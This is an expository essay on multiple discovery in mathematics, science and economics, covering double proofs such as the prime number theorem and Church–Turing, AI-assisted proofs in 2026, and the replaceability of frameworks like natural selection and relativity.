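Jacques Hadamard in France and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin in Belgium independently proved the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers thin out, in 1896. According to the theorem, the number of primes up to *x* is close to *x*/ln *x*, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the ratio of the two numbers approaches 1 as *x* grows. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the formula gives about 72,400. Adrien-Marie Legendre and Carl Friedrich Gauss had also independently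 conjectured the formula from tables around 1800, though Gauss didn't publish his version at the time.

Both started from a paper that Bernhard Riemann published in 1859 on the zeta function,

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

Leonhard Euler had shown that this equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − *p*^(−*s*)), for each prime *p*, so facts about the function are also facts about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex values of *s* and linked the primes to its zeros, the values of *s* at which it equals 0. In a later form, his formula is

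ψ(*x*) = *x* − Σ *x*^*ρ*/*ρ* − (small terms).

Here ψ(*x*) adds up ln *p* for every power of a prime *p* up to *x*, and the sum runs over the zeros *ρ* that matter for the theorem. Proving the theorem amounts to showing that ψ(*x*)/*x* approaches 1 as *x* grows.

A zero with real part *β* adds a term that grows like *x*^*β*. If *β* is below 1, that term eventually becomes negligible beside *x*. No zero has a real part above 1, so the main task left was to rule out a real part of exactly 1.

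Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin did this by different arguments. The tidiest version came slightly later. For any angle θ,

3 + 4 cos θ + cos 2θ = 2(1 + cos θ)² ≥ 0.

Applying this to Euler's product gives, for any σ above 1 and any real *t*,

ζ(σ)³ × |ζ(σ + *it*)|⁴ × |ζ(σ + 2*it*)| ≥ 1.

Suppose there were a zero at 1 + *it*. As σ falls towards 1, the first factor grows like 1/(σ − 1)³, the second shrinks at least as fast as (σ − 1)⁴, and the third stays bounded. The product would shrink to 0, but it has to be at least 1, so there is no such zero.

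Whitty (2018), in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, regards the two proofs of the prime number theorem as inevitable once Riemann had set out the plan. They still took 37 years, because Riemann had left important steps unproved and mathematicians lacked a general theory of the functions involved until Hadamard published one in 1893. This makes Hadamard harder to replace than the double proof suggests. If he had not worked on the theorem, de la Vallée Poussin's proof would still have appeared the same year. But that proof used Hadamard's theory, so it could have come much later if Hadamard had never taken up mathematics.

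### Nondeterministic space

Another famous double proof is short enough that people could have found it years earlier. It concerns *nondeterministic* machines, which are imaginary computers that can guess. Such a machine accepts an input if at least one sequence of guesses leads it to accept. It can confirm that a maze has a route to the exit by guessing the route one step at a time, storing only its current position. In 1964, Sige-Yuki Kuroda asked, in effect, whether such a machine could also confirm that no route exists without needing much more memory. Most researchers came to expect that it couldn't.

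Róbert Szelepcsényi, a student in Czechoslovakia, and Neil Immerman in the United States independently proved that the complement of any context-sensitive language is also context-sensitive, in papers published in 1987 and 1988. Both proofs work by counting the configurations that a nondeterministic machine can reach.

1. Treat each possible state of a computation as a point, with arrows to the states that can come next. Only one point, the start, is reachable in 0 steps.
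2. Suppose the machine knows that exactly *r* points are reachable in at most *d* steps. To confirm that a point *v* is out of reach in *d* + 1 steps, it goes through all the points, guesses which ones are reachable in *d* steps, guesses a route to each of those, and counts the routes that work. If the count is *r*, it has found every reachable point. If none of them is *v* or has an arrow to *v*, then *v* is out of reach. If the count falls short of *r*, some guess was wrong and the run ends without an answer.
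3. By doing this for every *v*, or guessing a route where there is one, the machine learns how many points are reachable in *d* + 1 steps.
4. It repeats this until *d* is as large as the number of points, and then checks the exit in the same way.

At any moment the machine stores only a few counters and the names of a few points, so it needs at most a constant multiple of the original memory.

The most important earlier step toward this discovery was Walter Savitch's 1970 result, which turned questions about memory into questions about routes through mazes. Counting is a familiar idea, but 17 years passed before anyone combined it with Savitch's result, and then two people did so at almost the same time. In 1987, other researchers had just shown that several classes of problem thought to be different were the same, in some cases by counting. This may have led both men to suspect that the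 expected answer was wrong. If so, *h*, the annual chance of discovery, was close to zero for years and then jumped.

### Unlocking ideas and big machinery

Whitty's essay, which began as a 2014 talk to historians of mathematics, collects many double proofs. He suggests that an "unlocking idea" stimulated some of them. The table lists four of his cases.

| Unlocking result | What followed | Gap |
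|---|---|---|
| Riemann's paper, 1859 | Two proofs of the prime number theorem, 1896 | 37 years |
| Marcus and Newman's weaker result on permanents (numbers calculated from square grids), about 1960 | Two proofs of van der Waerden's conjecture on permanents, about 1980 | about 20 years |
| Kleidman's classification theorem, 1987 | Three proofs of a property of Moufang loops (structures similar to groups), about 2003 | about 16 years |
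| Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım's work on prime gaps, 2005 | Zhang's and Maynard's separate advances on prime gaps, 2013 | 8 years |

The gaps between the unlocking ideas and the proofs are long compared with the time between duplicates, which is odd if those ideas had made the results imminent. But Whitty was looking for coincidences, and anyone with enough conjectures to choose from will find some that happened by luck alone. For example, if other mathematicians had a constant 1-in-37 chance each year after 1859 of proving the prime number theorem, a second proof would follow within a year of the first about 3% of the time.

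The last row is also a looser kind of duplicate, because Maynard's work came out months after Zhang's and used a different method to get a stronger result. Terence Tao came closer to duplicating Maynard's work, since he found the same method independently at about the same time.

Whitty thinks that "big machinery", by contrast, makes duplication less likely. His main example is the classification of the finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that many later proofs rely on. At first only a small circle of mathematicians could use it, and they could coordinate to avoid duplicating each other's work. He gives a similar example from graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. In 1977, Fiorini and Wilson made a conjecture about colouring such networks, and Fisk made the same one at the same time. It was not proved until 1998, when Tom Fowler did so in his doctoral dissertation.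 His supervisor was a leading expert on the machinery the proof used. Whitty calls the chance of a simultaneous proof "very remote".

The conjecture had two authors, but only one person proved it. This fits the chance account, in which a result is less likely to be duplicated the more ideas it combines. It also means that the most difficult theorems may be among the least replaceable, even when the conjecture is widely known. The nondeterministic-space theorem is a reason not to rely on this account too much, since it needed few ideas and still nobody found it for years.

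### Theorems that nobody had stated

When there is no conjecture to aim at, duplication depends on people asking the same question. Kazimierz Kuratowski characterised the networks that can be drawn on a flat surface without lines crossing. He was working on curves in topology, the study of properties that survive stretching. Orrin Frink and Paul Althaus Smith reached the same theorem in the United States and described it in terms of graphs. After Kuratowski's result appeared, they reduced their own to a one-line abstract, so anyone counting full papers would have missed it. Mathematicians in Moscow and Vienna also knew the theorem.

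Brian Blank, whom Whitty quotes, calls this kind of duplication *convergence*, meaning that research which started in different directions meets at one point. Whitty agrees that a framework for comparing such cases would be useful, but he finds it elusive. It would have to cover Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson, who proved the same theorem in algebra while working in close contact at the same university. It would also have to cover the regular patterns of tiles that Johannes Kepler classified in 1619 and that others, including an entomologist, classified again in 1887, 1905 and 1907. These people weren't working toward a common goal in any useful sense.

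His doubts seem justified. "Convergence" describes what happened after we know that two people reached the same theorem, but it gives no way to predict which theorems will have two discoverers. He is nearly as dissatisfied with saying that the time was ripe. In 1971, Stephen Cook in Toronto proved that a certain logic problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Leonid Levin found something roughly equivalent in Moscow. Whitty traces several lines of work on algorithms and optimisation that led to this result, and thinks that we learn more from them than from the general statement that it was due. (Cook and Levin also had to define the kind of hardness they were proving, so they duplicated part of a framework as well, as Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had with computability.)

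Fast-growing fields probably have more duplicates of this kind. Frank Harary, a graph theorist, thought independent discovery was "probably more the rule than the exception" in a field growing as quickly as his. A new field has a limited number of basic facts that are easy to find, and newcomers keep rediscovering them. In Price's orchard model, *m* is high for such a field, at least for the easier results. Harary didn't report a count, though, and a graph theorist hears more about duplicated results than about results nobody else was trying to prove.

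Shared surroundings can't explain every duplicate discovery. Seki Takakazu in Japan and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland both discovered the Bernoulli numbers, which appear in formulas for sums of powers. Their work was published posthumously, Seki's in 1712 and Bernoulli's in 1713. Historians who have looked for contact between the two traditions consider the discoveries independent.

### Proofs that others had already published

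In 1979, Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations. Most of it had already appeared in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan. Peter Cameron, whom Whitty cites, suggests that mathematicians overlooked Jordan's version because it wasn't much use until they had the classification of the finite simple groups. If he is right, the classification created a need for the theorem and gave both O'Nan and Scott a reason to prove it again.

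Such cases let us observe rediscovery long after the original date, but we can't determine *h* from them, because we would also need to know about all the forgotten theorems that nobody proved again. We only find out that a theorem was forgotten when somebody needs it.

AI systems have made some of these theorems easier to find. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found solutions already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

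GPT-5 had retrieved other people's proofs in this case, not rediscovered them. The episode shows that lists of open problems contain solved ones, so anyone who solves a problem from such a list may be duplicating earlier work without knowing it. This also makes AI proofs harder to classify, because if someone later finds an older proof of the same theorem, it may have been in the model's training data.

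### Soviet and American mathematics

The Cold War separated mathematicians for far longer than the First World War had separated scientists. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran studied what happened after the Cold War in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012).

Borjas and Doran found that the Soviet Union and the United States had specialised in different subfields of mathematics. Andrei Kolmogorov obtained major results in probability and the study of random processes from the 1930s onwards, and built a school in Moscow. His student Vladimir Arnold started the field of symplectic topology (a geometry that grew out of the study of motion). Clancy reports that American mathematicians did far less in these areas than Borjas and Doran would have expected from the size and breadth of American mathematics.

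When contact between American and Soviet mathematicians resumed, some Americans found answers they had been missing for decades. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the country who might know how to solve it. A Soviet mathematician was able to help because his colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers also rose sharply. There is much less evidence about what Soviet mathematicians had missed.

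In the same period, mathematicians on opposite sides of the divide proved some of the same theorems. Cook and Levin did, as did Immerman and Szelepcsényi. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson proved a theorem about the maximum flow through a network in 1954, and Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in Bratislava in 1956. The two sides could therefore reach the same theorems despite their isolation, but they didn't do so reliably.

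None of this yields a duplication rate. The difference in how many papers each side wrote on probability reflects what people chose to study, not whether anyone tried and failed to prove a particular theorem. To measure a rate, someone would have to check, for a sample of Soviet theorems, whether an American had proved each one before learning of the Soviet proof. The isolation was also incomplete, since American publishers translated several Soviet journals. Clancy points out that a 2–3% annual chance of rediscovery, taken literally, would leave most Soviet ideas unknown in a fully isolated United States. The reunion surprised many mathematicians, but he notes that the total number of papers and the citations to them changed little, so it's hard to say whether the gap was that large.

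### AI systems and independent proofs

AI helped produce two proofs of the same result in July 2026, although Whitty had expected computers to make simultaneous proofs rarer because large, coordinated teams would do the work. Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, submitted a proof about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop anyone from turning an encrypted message into two usable copies. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted a proof of the same result on the same day, three hours apart. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that Ragavan and Sahai had heard the question at the same institute that month, and that both papers credit the core ideas to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Neither paper had been peer reviewed by the end of July.

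This is a multiple by Merton's definition, since neither side knew of the other's work. It is weak evidence that two minds would have had the same idea, because the idea came from one model. That hardly matters for replaceability, since the result would have appeared the same day if Ragavan had never tried the problem. He had tried it a couple of years earlier, without AI, and failed.

Different companies' models can also duplicate each other. In May 2026, an AI system disproved Erdős's conjecture on unit distances, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Anthropic reported days later that its Claude Mythos model had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. The claim of independence is Anthropic's own, and it came after the other result was public.

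Clean cases of an AI system and unaided humans proving the same theorem are harder to find. The best-known candidate, from September 2026, concerns equations for fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved that a smooth outside force can make the equations for frictionless fluids break down. Hours later, OpenAI announced that its agents had proved that these equations can break down without any force, and had then proved breakdown with a force for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem* sets out these differences, which mean that the two sides proved related theorems rather than the same one. Both sides also built on, or at least came after, an unlocking idea from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years showing how such forces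 could work.

The two efforts also may not have been independent. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the problem only after hearing about his work, and OpenAI denies any connection. Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* reports that he and Alpöge had also used several AI models, including OpenAI's. Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that OpenAI's written proof was technically correct. OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. But Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a later paper which found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so checking the Lean proof doesn't establish that the written proof is correct.

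On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results, which an unreleased model had produced from about 4,000 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. This helps show that a proof is valid, but not that it is new. No independent human proof of any of these results seems to have been found, but a thorough search would take a long time. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, examined 38 of the families for new methods and explicitly did not try to establish priority. After the Erdős episode, it would be surprising if none of the 372 families had an overlooked predecessor.

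The release may also have forestalled some human proofs. It includes a proof, with a Lean certificate, of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems are hard to find. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, had worked towards a proof for much of her career. Aaronson (2026), *The Mathocalypse*, written by her husband, quotes messages in which she calls the model's construction "alien craziness" and says there may still be a proof by a more natural route. Given more time, she might have found a proof first. Anyone who looks for one now will know that the conjecture is true, so we can't learn how long a human proof would have taken without the release.

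The Riemann hypothesis came closest to being proved twice. It states that all the zeros that matter for the primes have a real part of exactly 1/2, which is much stronger than what Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin needed. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof made with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof of the original hypothesis, but not of the generalised version that Alpöge also claims.

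Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had tried to prove the generalised hypothesis without AI. Vakil had planned to wait another year, and TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* attributes the earlier release to Alpöge's announcement. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft. If Masullo can repair it, the result will be a good example of a human proof and an AI-assisted one reached separately, since another mathematician had already been reading his draft for months.

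Many of the proofs that now follow an AI result aren't independent. The October release ruled out Landau–Siegel zeros, hypothetical exceptions to the expected behaviour of primes, and mathematicians soon posted much simpler proofs, one three pages long. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes mathematicians now competing to find the shortest proof instead of racing to be first. Those who posted the simpler proofs knew the answer and had the first proof to work from, and several also used AI models, so counting proofs per theorem would greatly overstate independent discovery.

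For conjectures that somebody has already stated, *h* may now depend mostly on whether anyone gives the problem to a capable model, which Ananth says is the first thing people do when they hear of an open problem. The evidence is much weaker for theorems that nobody has stated. OpenAI's model was given its problems, so its successes don't show how often a model would come up with a question like Kuratowski's.

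## New conceptual frameworks

Exact duplicates of conceptual frameworks are scarce because two people who each invent a new way of describing a subject rarely choose the same terms. They also have no shared statement to check, as two mathematicians who prove the same theorem do. The scarcity could mean that frameworks depend more on the people who create them than theorems do, or only that historians use a stricter standard when they decide whether two frameworks are the same.

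In his 1972 article *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent described a double standard in how people compare science with art. They tend to assume that someone else would have found the structure of DNA if James Watson and Francis Crick had not, but that nobody else could have written Shakespeare's plays. Stent objected that this compares the content of a discovery with the exact form of a play. Nobody else would have written Watson and Crick's paper as they wrote it, and Shakespeare took many of his plots from other writers.

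Stent thought that without Watson and Crick, the parts of their discovery would have come out slowly, from several people, and made less of an impression. He concluded that science is more like art than scientists admit. Crick wrote in 1974 that he was not completely convinced, at least for DNA. The comparison can also be reversed, since plays look replaceable too if they are described loosely enough.

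### The discoverers of energy conservation

In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn published a study of how scientists came to believe that energy changes form but is never created or destroyed. According to Kipnis (2008), Kuhn treated this as a simultaneous discovery by twelve people between 1830 and 1850 and sorted them into three groups.

- Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludwig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz stated a general principle and put numbers to it.
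- Sadi Carnot and three others held that heat and mechanical work convert into each other at a fixed rate, which is only one case of the principle.
- Michael Faraday, Justus Liebig and two others wrote of a single indestructible "force" behind electricity, heat and motion, but did not give a general way to measure it.

In a passage that Whitty quotes, Kuhn concluded that this was the "rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the parts from which others soon put the theory together, and "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". Bowler and Morus (2020) add that the word "energy" came into use late, and that some of the supposed discoverers doubted whether energy really exists in nature. We could therefore reasonably count twelve discoverers, four, or none.

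The twelve may not have been independent either. *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, widens the group to twenty and finds that virtually all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. Liebig, for example, published a muddled criticism of the idea that a "vital force" does work inside living things. Mayer and Helmholtz didn't get the principle from him, but his criticism led both of them to ask where an animal's heat and motion come from.

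These objections make energy conservation a poor example of multiple discovery, but they are much weaker evidence that its discoverers were irreplaceable. If twenty people each held some of the pieces, and several held most of them, physics could probably have lost any one of these people without a long delay. When many people assemble a framework from parts, each contributor can be easy to replace even though nobody duplicates the framework.

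Some empirical findings have the same problem. In *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, Kuhn discusses oxygen, which at least three people have some claim to have discovered. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both collected the gas, but Priestley took it for ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance chemists believed burning things gave off. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as a distinct part of the air and rebuilt chemistry around it. Oxygen is a multiple if discovering it means collecting the gas, but if it means understanding what the gas is, Lavoisier has the best claim, although even he wrongly thought that all acids contain it.

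### Patinkin's central message

In *Michał Kalecki and the General Theory* (1989), the economist Don Patinkin proposes a test for such disputes, arguing that scientists deserve credit for a discovery only if it is part of the "central message" of their work, so that we can tell they "really meant it". He applied the test to John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* (1936), which explains how high unemployment can persist. Admirers of the Polish economist Michał Kalecki and of a group of economists in Stockholm said that these economists had reached the theory independently.

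Patinkin first had to define the theory, and in *On the Relation between Keynesian Economics and the "Stockholm School"* (1979) he did so by the role that changes in output play in bringing the economy into balance. Ohlin, one of the Stockholm economists, replied in *Keynesian Economics and the Stockholm School* (1979). He summarises the mechanism Patinkin had in mind, in which a change in investment changes total output, and this changes saving until saving equals investment again.

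Suppose people save a fifth of any change in their income, and firms cut investment by £10 million. Saving now exceeds investment, so firms can't sell everything they make, and they reduce output. Once output and incomes have fallen by £50 million, saving has fallen by £10 million and matches investment. The economy is then in balance, but with fewer people in work.

Patinkin examined what the Stockholm economists had written before 1934 and concluded that they had not reached this theory. In his book on the subject, he argues that they and Kalecki were mostly working on different problems, and that where the problem was similar, their treatment of it was not part of their central message.

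The test is sensible for awarding credit, because anyone who writes enough will make a few remarks that later look brilliant. But it also reduces the number of multiples counted. No one applies it to protein structures, and Hill and Stein counted two teams as rivals even where one may have solved only part of what the other was working on. Using Patinkin's test for frameworks and Hill and Stein's looser one for proteins would make frameworks look less prone to duplication even if the true rates were equal. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944*, a paper on other economists who might have anticipated Keynes, objects that Patinkin's emphasis on the central message neglects the established sociology of knowledge.

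To judge whether Keynes's theory was replaceable, we would need to ask whether economists could have built it from what Kalecki had written, and whether they would have. The central message also matters here, because readers are less likely to build on an idea that its author mentions only in passing.

Kalecki's work can still count as part of a multiple discovery if we describe it differently. Niehans (1992), in *Multiple Entdeckungen in der Wirtschaftstheorie* ("Multiple discoveries in economic theory"), pairs him with the Norwegian Ragnar Frisch. In 1933 both presented models of how a whole economy changes over time, which Niehans regards as the first of their kind.

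### One idea at four levels of detail

Whether marginal utility, the extra satisfaction a person gets from one more unit of a good, counts as a duplicated discovery can depend on how the idea is described. The usual account is that William Stanley Jevons, Carl Menger and Léon Walras discovered it independently in the early 1870s. Jaffé (1976), in *Menger, Jevons and Walras De-Homogenized*, argues that this account hides three quite different theories. The table sets out four descriptions, from coarse to fine, using his account and Niehans's.

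| Description | Who reached it |
|---|---|
| Each further unit of a good brings less satisfaction than the one before | Countless people since antiquity |
| What a good is worth to someone depends on the satisfaction from its last unit | Gossen, Jevons, Menger, Walras |
| People divide their income so that the last coin brings equal satisfaction in every use | Gossen, Jevons, Walras |
| The prices in all markets settle together, as the solution to one set of equations | Walras, Fisher |

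At the first level, the idea is common sense. At the second, it has four discoverers, counting Hermann Gossen, who published it in 1854 in a book that hardly anyone used. Niehans blames the book's lack of chapters and a table of contents, and its boring numerical examples. Menger no longer counts as a discoverer at the third level, and only Walras and the American Irving Fisher count at the fourth.

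Jaffé would divide the idea further. Walras's manuscripts show that he worked on a theory of connected markets for more than twelve years before he thought of marginal utility. He needed a way to explain why people trade, and late in 1872 Paul Piccard, a professor of mechanics, showed him how to express marginal utility mathematically. Jevons started instead from Jeremy Bentham's proposal to calculate pleasures and pains. Menger objected to mathematics as a method of economic research, and he thought people were too uncertain and badly informed for markets to reach the exact balance that Walras calculated.

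These differences affected later economics. Jaffé cites a study by George Stigler and Claire Friedland that counted citations in articles on value theory published between 1950 and 1968 by one group of American-trained economists. Walras was the third most cited author, while Menger and Jevons were cited far less. Yet Walras himself began the habit, in 1889, of listing the three men together as discoverers of the same thing.

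How replaceable Walras was also depends on the level of description. Without him, economists would still have had marginal utility in 1871, but they might have waited about 18 years longer for the system of equations. Fisher published one in 1892, and Niehans says Fisher wrote it before reading Walras's work on the subject. The delay would have been longer if Fisher had learned some of Walras's ideas from other people.

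### The same result through different frameworks

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every statement in a basic system of logic, whether it has a proof. Mathematicians had wanted such a procedure, but proving that none existed required a definition of "mechanical procedure", and Church and Turing each invented a different framework to provide one. Church, at Princeton, used the lambda calculus, a notation for building functions out of other functions. Turing, at Cambridge, imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape.

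Turing's argument is easiest to follow in a slightly later form.

1. Suppose that a machine H can tell whether any machine, given any input, will eventually stop.
2. Use H to build a machine D. Given the description of a machine, D asks H whether that machine stops when its input is its own description. If the answer is yes, D runs forever. If it is no, D stops.
3. Give D its own description. If D stops, then by its design it runs forever, and if it runs forever, it stops. This is a contradiction, so H can't exist.
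4. For any machine and input, we can write a statement of logic that has a proof exactly when the machine stops. A procedure that could decide every such statement would do the work of H, so it can't exist either.

Church showed that no function in his notation can determine whether an expression has a fully simplified form. Turing reached his result without knowing of Church's. Before his paper came out, he added a proof that their two definitions of computability cover the same functions.

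The theorem is therefore a clear multiple. Even the two frameworks are equivalent in what they can compute, but they differed in how convincing they were and what they were useful for. Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, had doubted Church's definition but accepted Turing's. Computer scientists later based programming languages on the lambda calculus and used Turing's machine to measure how much time and memory a problem needs. The theorem about nondeterministic space is part of that work on time and memory.

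Without Turing, someone else might still have described his machine. In the same year, Emil Post, in New York, described a worker who moves along a row of boxes and marks or erases them by fixed rules. This is almost Turing's machine, and Post hadn't seen Turing's paper. But Post's three-page paper didn't include the theorem or Turing's *universal* machine, which can imitate every other machine and is the idea closest to a modern computer.

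Calculus has a similar history. Newton had worked out his version by 1666, treating curves as the paths of moving points. Leibniz found his in 1675, using infinitely small differences. Both understood that finding the area under a curve is the reverse of finding its slope. Whitty suggests that Kuhn's phrase about a rapid and disorderly emergence would fit calculus too, since the two men approached it differently.

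Leibniz published in 1684, well before Newton published a full account, so other mathematicians would have had calculus by then, with little of its content missing, even if Newton had never lived. But its form also mattered. British mathematicians kept Newton's notation for over a century, and historians often give this as one reason they fell behind mathematicians on the Continent, who used Leibniz's.

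### Natural selection without Darwin

Darwin and Wallace's independent discovery of natural selection is the strongest counterexample to the idea that great frameworks need a particular author. Darwin wrote a long essay on the theory in 1844 but did not publish it. In 1858 Wallace, then collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, sent him a paper containing much the same theory. Both had compared related species across different places, and Niehans notes that both took inspiration from the economist Thomas Malthus, who wrote about populations outgrowing their food supply.

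Patrick Matthew had also described natural selection in 1831, in an appendix to a book about growing timber for ships. He would get no credit under Patinkin's test. His appendix shows that someone could arrive at the idea decades before the *Origin of Species*, and that publishing it wasn't enough to start a new biology.

Brooke sums up Merton's view of such cases as the claim that if Darwin had not reached his theory first, someone else would have. The historian Peter Bowler disagrees in *Darwin Deleted* (2013), in which he imagines that Darwin died on the voyage of the *Beagle*. Bowler thinks that biologists would still have accepted evolution in the nineteenth century, but that the theory of natural selection would not have emerged until the early twentieth.

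Part of Bowler's case is that Wallace's theory differed from Darwin's. Darwin argued from the way breeders select animals, while Wallace thought domestic animals were a misleading guide to wild ones. Bowler also reads Wallace's paper as more about competition between varieties than between individuals. Wallace was a little-known collector on the other side of the world, without Darwin's twenty years of evidence, so he would have needed a long time to persuade anyone.

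Bowler's other evidence is how biologists responded after 1859. Most soon accepted that species evolve, but many doubted that natural selection was the main cause and preferred alternatives such as the inheritance of characteristics that animals acquire during their lives. Natural selection became widely accepted only after biologists had combined it with genetics. Bowler expects that without Darwin to argue for natural selection, biologists would have developed the alternatives further.

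The disagreement is largely about what counts as the arrival of natural selection. If the bare idea is enough, the delay without Darwin is close to zero, because Wallace had it in 1858. A delay of several decades seems plausible if the theory also needed enough evidence that biologists had to respond to it. Bowler's evidence also suggests that Darwin's early start made less difference than the dates imply, since many biologists set natural selection aside for much of the time he had gained.

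### Special and general relativity

Einstein's two theories of relativity are useful to compare because they have the same author but very different rivals. In special relativity (1905), the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone moving at a steady speed, so measurements of time and length depend on the observer's motion. General relativity (1915) explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

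By 1905, other physicists had worked out most of special relativity. Hendrik Lorentz had published equations for converting one observer's measurements into another's, and Henri Poincaré had corrected them and stated a principle of relativity. Einstein later said that special relativity had been ripe for discovery in 1905. Lorentz still believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, so a historian who counts giving up the ether as part of the discovery may still credit it to Einstein alone. But physicists could have made many of the same predictions with Lorentz's equations.

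Far fewer people were close to finding general relativity. Einstein started in 1907 from the idea that someone in free fall does not feel their own weight. By 1912 he had realised that he needed the geometry of curved spaces, which few physicists knew, and he found the final equations in November 1915. On the chance account, a theory that combines several unfamiliar ideas should have few duplicates.

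The mathematician David Hilbert came closest to duplicating the work, arriving at nearly the same equations as Einstein in the same month. Historians dispute how complete his first version was. But he had heard Einstein lecture on the unfinished theory that summer, so he was solving a problem that Einstein had already set up. A second person could complete the central equations within months once the framework existed, but nobody else seems to have been close to developing the framework itself.

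Even so, physicists without Einstein might have reached the equations of general relativity some decades later, and might have thought about them quite differently. In lectures in the early 1960s, Richard Feynman derived the equations by treating gravity as a force like those in particle physics, without assuming at the start that space is curved. He knew the answer he was aiming for, so his derivation is much weaker evidence than an independent discovery would be.

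### Counting new terms

We can't calculate a duplication rate from famous frameworks, for the same reason that we can't from lists of multiples. Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, come closest to measuring one. They collected 6,456 papers by people connected with evolutionary medicine, which applies evolutionary biology to health. They looked for technical words that first appeared in the collection between 2007 and 2011 and continued to appear afterwards.

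Clancy reports that 3,488 new terms reappeared in at least one later year. For 197 of these (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the term in the same year. He thinks this overstates independent discovery and that about 2–3% is more plausible.

One reason is that the 5.6% includes cases where authors used a new term in several of their own papers. Painter and colleagues removed these cases when they looked closely at five terms that appeared in every later year.

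| Term | Year | Papers that introduced it | Independent introductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolites | 2007 | 5 | 5 |
| Chromatin | 2008 | 3 | 3 |
| Triglyceride | 2009 | 5 | 5 |
| Epigenome | 2010 | 6 | 3 |
| Exome | 2011 | 3 | 3 |

The 22 papers counted as 19 independent introductions because four of the papers on the epigenome (the chemical controls that turn genes up or down) had authors in common. Here "independent" means only that the papers shared no authors and didn't cite one another. All five words were already in use in other fields, so Painter and colleagues measured the borrowing of concepts rather than their invention, and several authors quite likely picked up a term from the same outside source.

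Papers can also introduce the same word without sharing an idea. Of the papers that introduced "triglyceride", a type of fat, some were about the liver, one was about how rats' lungs mature and another was about the health of people in Samoa. None of them shared any references. Even described broadly, they would hardly count as one discovery.

The method can also miss duplicates when two people give the same new framework different names, because it searches for shared words. It would not have matched Church's paper with Turing's, or the early writers on energy with one another. The 5.6% figure is probably too high as a rate for borrowed concepts, and it is very weak evidence of how often new frameworks are duplicated.

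### Niehans's cases in economics

Niehans surveys a broader, though not random, sample: the major contributions to economic theory. He finds signs that most of them would have appeared without their authors. The discoverers often had little in common. Johann von Thünen, a landowner in northern Germany, and John Bates Clark, an American moralist, both concluded that workers and owners of capital earn what the last unit of labour or capital adds to production. Niehans infers that economists duplicate each other's work mainly because they respond to the same gaps and contradictions in existing theory, rather than to the same events.

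He also blames poor communication, and shows how it alone could produce multiples. In his model, economists notice two-thirds of discoveries and overlook the rest. Someone later repeats each overlooked discovery, a third of the repeats are overlooked too, and so on. Out of 729 discoveries, 486 would have one discoverer, 162 two, 54 three and 18 four. Merton's collection has 179, 51 and 17 in the last three groups. The model fits about as well as the versions of Price's model discussed earlier, but in this one nothing stays undiscovered for good. Niehans warns that it is too crude to take literally.

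To find true singletons, Niehans looks for important ideas that economists ignored for years and that nobody repeated in the meantime, but he finds only a few.

- Richard Cantillon's eighteenth-century model traced the price of every good back to the land needed to produce it.
- John von Neumann founded game theory, the study of strategic choices, in 1928. It had little effect until he and Oskar Morgenstern published a book on it in 1944.
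- Wassily Leontief's input-output analysis, from the 1930s, tracks what each industry buys from the others.
- John Muth proposed *rational expectations* in 1961. This means assuming that the people in an economic model forecast as well as the model itself does. Economists made little use of it for ten years.

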